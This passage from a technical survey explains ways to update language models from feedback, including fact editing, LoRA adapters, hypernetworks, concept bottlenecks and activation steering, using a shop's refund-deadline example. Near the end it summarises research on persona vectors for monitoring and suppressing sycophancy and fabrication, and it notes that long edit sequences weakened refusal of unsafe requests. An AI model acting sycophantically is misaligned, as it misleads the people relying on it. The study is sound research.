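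The outputs for the preserved keys can't change, however large the edit is. In the refund example, protecting "exchange" limits the edit to the direction (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to the key for "exchange". The output for "refund" can still reach (1, 1), if we ignore a term that limits the size of the edit, and the output for "exchange" stays at (0.8, 0.6). But the output for "opening hours" moves from (0, 1) to (0, −0.33), because its key wasn't protected. If the shop protected that key too, no direction would be left for the edit, so the shop couldn't make it.

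Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves more room for edits, but the protection is only approximate. Fang and colleagues estimate the preserved keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Those facts leave few directions completely unused, so the method also allows edits in directions that they use very little. The table shows CounterFact results for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 after 2,000 edits.

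| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best method here, but specificity still fell by more than 20 points. The results for ROME and MEMIT are worse than they look because each question compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model so damaged that it assigned probabilities at random would still score about 50 on every test. AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model, since MEMIT already had a success rate of 98.6% on GPT-J.

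### Facts that should change as well

After the shop changes the deadline to 30 days, the answer to "Can I return this coat after 45 days?" should change from yes to no. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects. For example, an edit that gives someone a new sibling should also change the answer to a question about the siblings' professions, but not the answer to who the person's mother is.

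"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on five small sets of related questions and one set about other names for the same subject. It counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the method and the type of fact. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject, but much less reliably to facts that required reasoning. After ROME edits, GPT-J was right on 53.8% of logical consequences when the edits concerned randomly chosen subjects, but on only 5.5% when they concerned popular ones. Popular subjects have more related facts, which may make them harder to edit consistently.

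The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, an older model with seven billion weights. It declined to answer in 45% and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. An edit can therefore give the assistant the correct deadline but introduce a new error about late returns.

Researchers are still working on this problem. Judging by its title, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) optimises an edit together with its neighbouring facts.

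### Where to make the edit

ROME's inventors took its success as evidence that they had found where models store facts. In their experiments, editing worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, as their tracing had suggested. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) disputes this inference. A successful edit in one place doesn't rule out that editing elsewhere would work as well or better.

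Later experiments support the objection. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one part of a model at a time, including 160 places in Llama 3. Nearly every place gave almost perfect success on the edited questions, but the choice affected generalisation and side effects. Models answered paraphrased questions best after edits to early layers, and kept their general abilities best after edits to later ones. The best compromise was layer 22 in Llama 3 but layer 6 in a Qwen model of similar size. An engineer therefore has to test where to edit a particular model, and can't infer the best place just by tracing where it recalls facts.

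### Editing under realistic conditions

Near-perfect success rates also depended on how researchers ran the tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama 2 had answered wrongly. The usual tests gave success rates of about 96%, but when the edited model answered normally, it was right 38.5% of the time on average. That accuracy ranged from 1.2% for GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, to 61.1% for fine-tuning, with ROME at 58.5%.

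The usual tests help the model in two ways that a customer can't. Suppose the right answer is "30 days" and the model writes "60". The test still supplies "30" before the model predicts the next token, so the model gets credit for "days". The test also cuts the answer to the length of the correct one, so "30 days or maybe 60 days" would count as right.

Yang and colleagues measured these effects on Llama 3 with 3,000 questions, removing the help one step at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

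| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The biggest drop came from leaving the stopping point to the models. Many gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Asked about the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over.

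### Long sequences of edits

Corrections usually arrive one after another, and specialized editing methods did worst in this setting. After 1,000 separate edits with ROME or MEMIT, three models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly in realistic tests. MEND scored zero on the two models it could edit. The average over all methods was about 9%, but only about 3% without fine-tuning, which averaged 40.5%. Fine-tuning also seriously damaged the models, which scored between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions.

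The earlier paper *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J up to 2,000 times with ROME or MEMIT. Performance on neighbouring facts got steadily worse with both methods, and a single bad ROME edit could disable the model. MEMIT was more robust and forgot just over a third as many earlier edits, but its individual edits succeeded less often.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* then argued that researchers had also been fine-tuning badly, by training on one correction until the model learned it, then moving on to the next and never returning. Normal training goes through the whole set repeatedly. In the refund example, correcting "refund" and then restoring "exchange" leaves 64% of the original error for "refund". If the shop repeats both corrections in turn, the error falls to 41% after the second pass and 11% after the fifth, because each correction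 undoes less of the other.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this change alone raised success on 1,000 edits from 75.3% to 99.7% for Llama 3 and from 41.1% to 100% for Mistral, another seven-billion-weight model. Training on several corrections at a time then reduced the damage to general ability. Larger batches had made fine-tuning worse in the *Mirage* tests, but those runs still finished each batch before starting the next. Yang and colleagues' full method also trains only one well-chosen part of the model. The table compares it with special editors after 3,000 edits, using realistic answers. General ability is the average score on five standard tests, on which the unedited models scored 57.3 and 58.5.

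| Model and method | Success | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 39.6 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | 2.7 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | 98.9 | 74.4 | 59.1 |

Fine-tuning had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the best generalisation in six. After 100,000 edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, success was 99.8%, generalisation was 57.6%, and general ability had fallen only from 64.8 to 62.5. Fine-tuning's weakest result was on CounterFact with the smaller Qwen model, where it passed 11.8% of the generalisation questions, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. Those questions put irrelevant text before the original prompt, and the team reports that training on similar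 examples fixes the problem.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because fine-tuning could return to old corrections while the other methods saw each one only once. A shop that used fine-tuning would have to keep every correction and retrain on the growing set. Retraining after each of 1,000 corrections, with a single pass each time, would take 500,500 training examples in total. Retraining after every 100 corrections would reduce this to 5,500. The main tests also didn't measure whether neighbouring facts stayed the same, so the assistant could keep its general ability but start wrongly giving customers 30 days for exchanges.

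Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results for the AlphaEdit editing method and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, partly because the method relies on assumptions about how a model is built. Long sequences of edits also made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests, even though none of the edits concerned safety. Developers who edit facts therefore need to repeat their safety tests as well.

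Other editors have remained stable over more edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) introduces a method that stayed stable for 10,000 edits on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. It penalises movement away from the original weights instead of forbidding particular changes, and the computation needed for an edit doesn't grow with the number of earlier ones. The method would avoid the repeated retraining that fine-tuning needs, but the tests covered only models with seven or eight billion weights. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the editors that remain stable over long sequences all rescale each new update using running statistics from earlier ones. Removing this step made performance collapse immediately. With it, early edits could even help later ones succeed. Their analysis suggests that successive updates become nearly perpendicular and stay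 limited in size, so they interfere less.

All the models named in these long tests date from 2024 or earlier, so it isn't certain that the results apply to current ones.

### Editing or putting the fact in the prompt

The shop could also leave the weights unchanged and add "The refund deadline is 30 days" to the assistant's prompt. Cohen and colleagues tested this approach by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On average, this beat ROME on ripple effects by more than 10 percentage points for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and by 29 points for LLaMA. A customer is usually better off with no answer than with a wrong deadline, and when LLaMA failed, it declined to answer in 71% of cases with the fact in its prompt, compared with 45% after a ROME edit.

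A likely reason for the difference is that the model can use a sentence in its prompt at any step of its reasoning, whereas an edit changes what it recalls at a few particular points. A prompt is also easy to inspect, and the shop can remove a fact from it by deleting a line.

The drawback is that the program has to supply the fact every time it is relevant. One sentence adds little to a prompt, but 10,000 corrections of 20 tokens each would add 200,000 tokens to every prompt. The shop would need a search system to pick the relevant ones, and the assistant would still say "60" whenever the search missed the refund policy. Editing the weights adds nothing to the prompt and needs no search. But the prompt is safer for a policy that changes often, because each edit risks side effects that the shop would have to test for.

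### Which feedback suits editing

Editing needs feedback that identifies a subject and supplies the right answer. An employee who changes "60" to "30" provides both, and a program could extract them from "That was the old deadline. It's 30 days now." A thumbs-down gives ROME no target. Even the refund correction may not be ideal, since Meng and colleagues didn't study numerical knowledge.

The legal department's rule that the assistant must take every deadline from the current policy is harder to turn into an edit, because it covers many subjects and the correct answers change whenever the policy does. A friendlier tone or a value such as honesty has no particular subject or target word, because it should affect nearly every answer a little. An engineer could train the model on examples of friendly or honest answers, but that would be fine-tuning rather than correcting a fact.

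Editing can still make small changes to a model's judgement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) describes attempts to make a model evaluate things as a particular expert would. When the expert's judgements were already close to the model's, AlphaEdit came close to fine-tuning and sometimes did slightly better. When the judgements differed greatly, fine-tuning worked better. The size of the change therefore matters as well as its kind. For example, an edit that slightly adjusts how strictly a model marks essays may work even though there is no wrong fact to correct.

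## Training a small set of weights or steering internal concepts

ROME and AlphaEdit calculate a change to the weights from a corrected fact, while parameter-efficient tuning finds the change by ordinary training on examples, comparisons or rewards. The dataset $D$ and the loss $L$ stay the same, but the developer restricts which weights training can change, which shrinks $\Theta$ to a smaller set $\Theta'$. This restriction contains no feedback, so a shop that wants the answer "30" and a rival that wants "60" could choose the same $\Theta'$ and still get different answers by training on different data.

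### Adapters, prefixes and LoRA

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby and others, 2019) introduced adapters for language models, which are small modules placed between the existing layers. Each adapter compresses the list of numbers for each token into a shorter list, applies a simple function, expands the result and adds it to the original. Training changes the adapters and leaves nearly everything else frozen. For each task, the adapters added 3.6% to the number of weights in BERT, an early Google model, and performance on a set of language tests came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning. But adapters add a little computation every time the model runs.

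In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang left the original weights alone and trained a short series of vectors, which the attention modules process as if they came from extra tokens before the prompt. The vectors don't have to match real words, so gradients can adjust them freely. This method trains about 0.1% as many weights as full fine-tuning.

LoRA, which Hu and others published in 2021, is now the most common method. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

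$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

The matrix $W$ is $d \times k$, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank. The scaling factor $\gamma$ is fixed. The table gives the number of trained weights for a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix.

| Method | Trained weights | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
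| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

The rank limits how many independent changes LoRA can make to one matrix. In the two-number example from model editing, ROME moved the output for "refund" by (0, 1). LoRA with rank 1 could learn the same change, but it can only move outputs by multiples of a single vector. It would need rank 2 to also move the output for "opening hours" by (1, 0).

Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. $A$ has to start with random numbers. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradients for the two thin ones are

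$$\nabla_B L=\gamma\,GA^\top,\qquad \nabla_A L=\gamma\,B^\top G$$

If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training would never begin.

Training only the adapter mainly saves memory. Training normally stores a gradient and some running statistics for every weight it may change. For a model with 70 billion weights, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory for full fine-tuning at more than 560 gigabytes. After training, a developer can add $\gamma BA$ to $W$ permanently, which avoids extra computation when the model runs, or keep the adapter as a separate file.

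### What a small update learns and forgets

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on programming and mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or much smaller sets of questions and answers. The table gives each method's best score on a test of the new skill.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
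|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA fell behind on raw text but kept up on questions and answers, which are closer to the feedback people give. It needed a high rank for programming, though. After four passes through the programming questions, rank 16 scored only 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%.

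The team measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on raw code, the LoRA model averaged 61.7% and the fully fine-tuned one 54.5%. After training on raw mathematical text, LoRA had learned less but forgotten almost as much, averaging 61.6% against 61.3% for full fine-tuning. On the programming questions, LoRA with rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training, did not reduce forgetting in this way.

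The gap on raw text may exist because full fine-tuning makes complicated changes. Biderman and colleagues needed a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA to account for 90% of the variation in these changes to a matrix. This doesn't prove the task requires such a high rank, because a simpler change might work equally well even if full fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

Earlier comparisons disagree about whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives some reasons. Some studies applied LoRA to only two of the attention matrices in each layer, which puts it at a disadvantage. Others favoured it by using the same data to choose the best version of a model and to report its score. One study that avoided this problem and repeated each run 10 to 20 times found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

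*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, examines when the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappears. In its experiments, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and finished equally well if it changed all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and the adapter had enough capacity for the information in the data. A LoRA on attention alone did worse than one on the feed-forward modules with about the same number of weights. The best step size for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses the full fine-tuning setting will probably get a poor result and may wrongly blame the rank. Large batches put LoRA at a disadvantage that a higher rank didn't fix.

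Thinking Machines also calculates that LoRA needs about two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per training pass. For a matrix with $N$ rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ for the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back and $N^2$ for the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the last part with smaller operations, for a total of $2N^2+6Nr$, which is 67% of the full amount when $N=4{,}096$ and $r=8$. However, Biderman and colleagues found that with standard software, LoRA often trained more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

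### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

An adapter needs enough weights to store what it learns in training. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per weight, and estimates that text contains about one bit of information per token for a language model. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for an eight-billion-weight Llama model has about three million weights, so it could store roughly six million bits. If the shop had 10,000 corrected answers of 100 tokens each, memorising them all would take only about one million bits.

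Reinforcement learning supplies much less information. A policy gradient method multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by the answer's advantage. The gradient depends only on the model and its answer, so information about what people want can come only from the advantage, which depends on the reward. If the reward only marks an answer right or wrong, each answer supplies at most about one bit, however long it is. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has about ten times that many weights, and in the company's experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on such problems.

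The argument doesn't apply to all feedback. Self-distillation from a customer's comment gives every token its own advantage, so one answer can supply many bits of information, and this kind of training may need a larger adapter.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the idea much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_i v_iP_i\Bigr)V^\top$$

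$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original matrix, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes in all) with reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model with seven billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that supervised training cannot separate these from the details that matter.

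The jump to 91% probably overstates what the model learned. In other experiments in the paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. The different starting scores suggest that prompting or grading affects the result a good deal. Averages over six mathematics tests are more convincing. They rose from 40.3% before training to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

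Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so Morris and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge and learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for similar results, and Qwen's earlier training data may have included similar problems. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show that 13 numbers could teach an assistant a shop's new policy.

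Such a small update does make it possible to limit how badly a model has overfitted. If $b$ bits describe the update and $n$ independent problems make up the training set, a standard result limits the drop in accuracy on new problems of the same kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the drop is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The limit is about 10 percentage points for 26 bytes, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, assuming the developer fixes everything except the 13 numbers in advance. For three million weights of 16 bits each, the formula gives a limit far above 100 points, which is useless. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain similar but tighter guarantees.

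Other work from 2026 supports small updates in reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in RLHF with PPO. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to learn from reflections on their attempts, a rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition while training 1.3% as many weights. The gap was about 1.6 percentage points, or half a problem on a 30-problem test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did.

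### When corrections keep arriving

A small change to the weights can still do a lot of damage. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared models by writing each weight matrix as a sum

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

in which each term turns one input direction $v_i$ into one output direction $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strong directions already in the matrix. LoRA often added strong new ones that were unlike any of the originals, which the team called intruder dimensions. These became rarer at very high ranks.

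To test whether the new directions caused forgetting, the researchers weakened them after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, they cut the strongest one in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by only 0.1%, while forgetting fell by 33.3%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting instead. This is much better evidence than a correlation, and a developer may be able to repair an adapter this way without more training.

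Intruders matter more when training happens repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small older model, on six tasks in turn. After each task, they added the LoRA changes to the weights and started a new adapter. LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning after one task, but here it forgot more, with the lowest ranks forgetting the most, and each task had added its own intruders. A company that merges a new adapter every month could have the same problem, even if each update seems harmless by itself. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this accumulation, but the program then has to choose the right one for each question.

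### An adapter for each user

Separate adapters suit feedback that applies to one person. An eight-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a full copy for each of 1,000 users would take 16 terabytes. Giving each user a rank-1 adapter of three million weights instead would take 6 gigabytes. A server can keep one copy of the original model in memory with many adapters and answer several users at once. One user's preference for very short answers then doesn't affect anyone else, and deleting her adapter removes what the model learned from her feedback.

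In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Zhaoxuan Tan and others found that personal adapters did better than methods that put a user's history in the prompt. But many users give very little feedback. Twenty comparisons contain at most 20 bits of information, far too few to determine three million weights, so training could easily fit chance patterns in those 20 choices. Choosing one of 32 ready-made styles takes only five bits. A system that has already learned from other people or tasks can therefore do more with the same feedback.

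### Turning a description into weights

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another. *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), by Charakorn and others at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trains one to produce a LoRA from a description of a task:

$$(A_\ell,B_\ell)=h_\phi(\text{description},\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ identifies the matrix to change, and $\phi$ is the hypernetwork's weights. The researchers trained the hypernetwork in two ways. In one, it learned to reproduce existing LoRAs. In the other, they put the LoRA it generated into a language model and adjusted $\phi$ to reduce the model's usual loss on examples of the task. The second method worked much better on new tasks, probably because LoRAs for similar tasks can have very different weights.

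Once trained, the hypernetwork needs no examples for a new task and produces an adapter in one pass. It can therefore turn domain-level feedback in ordinary language into an update to the model's weights. The generated adapters helped on unseen tasks but generally did worse than adapters trained on those tasks. They also depended on descriptions that matched the task well. A language model wrote the descriptions in the experiments, and ones that people write in a hurry might work less well.

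Later systems generate adapters from other kinds of text. *Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (2025) uses a few example prompts without answers. Sakana AI's *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) uses a document, so that the model can later answer questions about it without having it in the prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* would suit the shop's policy page better than a method that uses a task description, but the shop would still have to test whether the model gives the right deadline.

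### Correcting a concept

None of these methods lets a person see why the assistant gave the wrong deadline. A concept bottleneck model makes this easier, because its answer depends only on the concepts it has predicted:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Koh and others proposed the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on X-rays and photographs of birds. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that concept and the model recalculates its diagnosis.

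Suppose the refund assistant has a concept $c$ for "the current policy applies", from 0 to 1, and chooses between "30" and "60" with

$$P(\text{"30"})=\sigma(6c-3)$$

If $g$ sets $c$ to 0.3, "30" has a probability of 0.23. An employee who sees the mistake can set $c$ to 1, which raises the probability to 0.95. This corrects only one answer, so the shop has to train $g$ on the corrected concept to prevent the same mistake later.

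A list of concepts can't describe everything in a paragraph, so a language model needs other information too. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) adds a second, unlabelled set of numbers alongside the concepts when generating text. Those numbers could also carry information about a concept, and a person's correction to that concept might then have no effect. Training discourages this by penalising the unlabelled numbers for containing information about the named concepts. A user can then change the text by raising or lowering a concept, provided it is on the list.

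Yang's *Human in the Loop* slides contain both classifications of concept bottlenecks. They present the method as a parameter update but also reproduce the table by Chen and colleagues, which has concept representations in the loss column. The training loss helps to explain how this can happen:

$$L'=L_{\text{answer}}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept}}(\hat c_j,c_j)$$

People have to label the concepts $c_j$ in each example, which changes $D$. The second term changes $L$. Forcing every answer to depend on the concepts changes which models are possible, which changes $\Theta$. The level of feedback also varies, since choosing the list of concepts is domain-level and labelling an X-ray is observation-level. Chen and colleagues' categories therefore describe parts of an update, and a named method may belong in several of them. Correcting a concept while the model is in use doesn't change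 $D$, $L$ or $\Theta$.

Yang's later slides add parameter-efficient tuning to the parameter updates and describe it as using "small interaction data" to steer a model. That description combines the choice of how much data to use with the separate choice of how many weights to train. A developer could use the same small dataset with full fine-tuning, or train a LoRA on billions of tokens.

### Adding a direction to internal states

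Activation steering, which made the models trained on 4chan text less toxic, needs a direction to add to the model's internal activity. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), by Panickssery and others, finds one by collecting pairs of examples that do and don't show a behaviour and averaging the difference in activity:

$$v=\text{mean}(h\mid\text{behaviour})-\text{mean}(h\mid\text{no behaviour}),\qquad h'=h+sv$$

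Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at some layer, and $s$ sets the strength. A negative $s$ suppresses the behaviour.

Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a layer's constant term, so steering is also an update to the model's parameters. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, it changes only 4,096 values.

Steering in the last layer raises the score of token $j$ by $s\,w_j\cdot v$. Suppose the shop finds a vector that raises the score of "30" by 2 and lowers the score of "60" by 1. The table shows its effect on two questions.

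| Token | Refund, before | Refund, after | Exchange, before | Exchange, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| "30" | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| "90" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The vector corrects most refund answers but also makes "30" the most likely answer about exchanges, where the correct answer is 60 days. Steering therefore suits tone better than facts, because a friendlier tone is usually welcome in answers to both questions.

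*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and others, compared steering with simpler ways to control a model. The researchers tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and writing fluently, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S=\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}$$

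An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero. Steering so strongly that the text becomes gibberish therefore doesn't improve the overall score.

Prompting steered the model best, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped to find medical tokens for filtering, were not competitive. Simple differences between average activations were among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present. The test favored prompting, because it is easy to ask a model to mention a concept. Still, a developer should try prompting before searching for an internal direction. Such directions may be more useful for monitoring a model than for controlling it.

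### Steering during training

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used directions to monitor, control and train models. Given a trait's name and description, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions that might reveal it. The trait's direction is the difference between the average internal activity in answers that show the trait and in answers that don't. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two models with seven and eight billion weights.

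Fine-tuning on flawed data shifted the models along these directions, and the size of the shift correlated closely with how strongly the trait appeared afterwards. Subtracting a trait's vector from the finished model weakened the trait but could also reduce general ability. The researchers therefore tried adding the unwanted trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards.

This works much like inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the instruction. A flattering training answer changes the weights less if the sycophancy vector has already made flattery likely, and removing the vector removes the tendency to flatter that it added.

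In the experiments, steering during training limited the unwanted traits and preserved general ability better than steering afterwards. Developers could also use the vectors to identify risky training data in advance, by measuring how much further the model's internal activity lay along a trait's direction for the training answers than for its own answers to the same prompts. This method found some examples that a language model had failed to flag, which a developer could then remove from the dataset.

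Someone still has to name a trait before a vector can be found for it. OpenAI might have used a sycophancy vector to spot the problem with its GPT-4o update early, but only if somebody had thought to look for that trait.

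## Experiments that compare the kinds of update

Most studies compare a new method with methods that use different data, so it is hard to tell whether the feedback or the way of using it caused the difference in results. A few experiments give several methods the same feedback. A short calculation helps interpret these experiments by showing that some methods that look quite different have the same ideal result.

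### Why weights and rewards gave the same answer

Reward-weighted regression and the RLHF objective both raised the probability of "30" from 0.20 to 0.65 when $\beta$ was 0.5. To see why, suppose a developer trained a model by supervised learning to imitate $p^*$, the best policy under the RLHF objective. The average loss on a prompt would be

$$-\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

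The right side is an average over the reference model's answers, so the developer can estimate it by sampling $n$ answers from that model:

$$L\approx-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\ln p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

This is reward-weighted regression, apart from the division by $Z(x)$. For a single question, $Z(x)$ only rescales the loss, so both methods give 0.65.

$Z(x)$ matters when there are several questions. Reward weighting gave the ten answers about opening hours a total weight of 74 and the ten refund answers only 23. Dividing each weight by $Z(x)$, which is 7.39 for opening hours and 2.28 for refunds, gives each question a total weight of 10. Advantage-weighted regression does nearly the same thing by subtracting the average score from each score. Subtracting $\beta\ln Z(x)$ instead would be equivalent to dividing the weight by $Z(x)$. For the refund question,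 $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is 0.41 but the average score is 0.20, so the refund answers got a total weight of 15 instead of 10.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) interprets $p^*$ as the result of Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the feedback as the evidence. In the refund example, the prior odds of "30" are 0.25. The evidence multiplies them by 7.39, giving odds of 1.85, or a probability of 0.65.

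The two methods still measure the distance to $p^*$ in opposite directions. Supervised imitation minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$, and RLHF minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. Both are zero when the model equals $p^*$, but if the model can't represent $p^*$, the two methods may produce different models. Suppose training could only leave the refund assistant unchanged or make it say "30" 98% of the time and each of the other deadlines 1% of the time.

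| Quantity to minimise | Assistant unchanged | "30" at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised imitation | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| RLHF | 0.42 | 0.36 |

RLHF would make this change to the assistant, but supervised imitation would not, because $p^*$ still gives "60" a probability of 0.31 and the changed assistant almost never says it.

Sampling also affects the methods differently. If the ten refund answers included one "30" instead of two, the target probability under reward weighting would be 0.45, and with three it would be 0.76. About 11% of the time, the sample would include no "30" and the weights would contain no information. Reinforcement learning has the same problem in its first batch, but it can draw later batches from an improved model. It can also give wrong answers a negative advantage, while the weights in reward-weighted regression are always positive.

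### Five ways to use the same scores in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use feedback: filtering, conditional training, reward-weighted regression, advantage-weighted regression and unlikelihood. Their version of unlikelihood applies the usual loss to segments that score well and a penalty to every token in the others. Each model had 124 million weights and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

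Programs supplied all the scores: the classifier of toxic comments, a program that counted personal data such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another that counted violations of Python's official style guide. The researchers then ran the same programs on 4,096 samples from each trained model. To estimate general ability, they measured how far each model's probabilities were from those of GPT-3, or a related code model, on text that GPT-3 or the code model had written.

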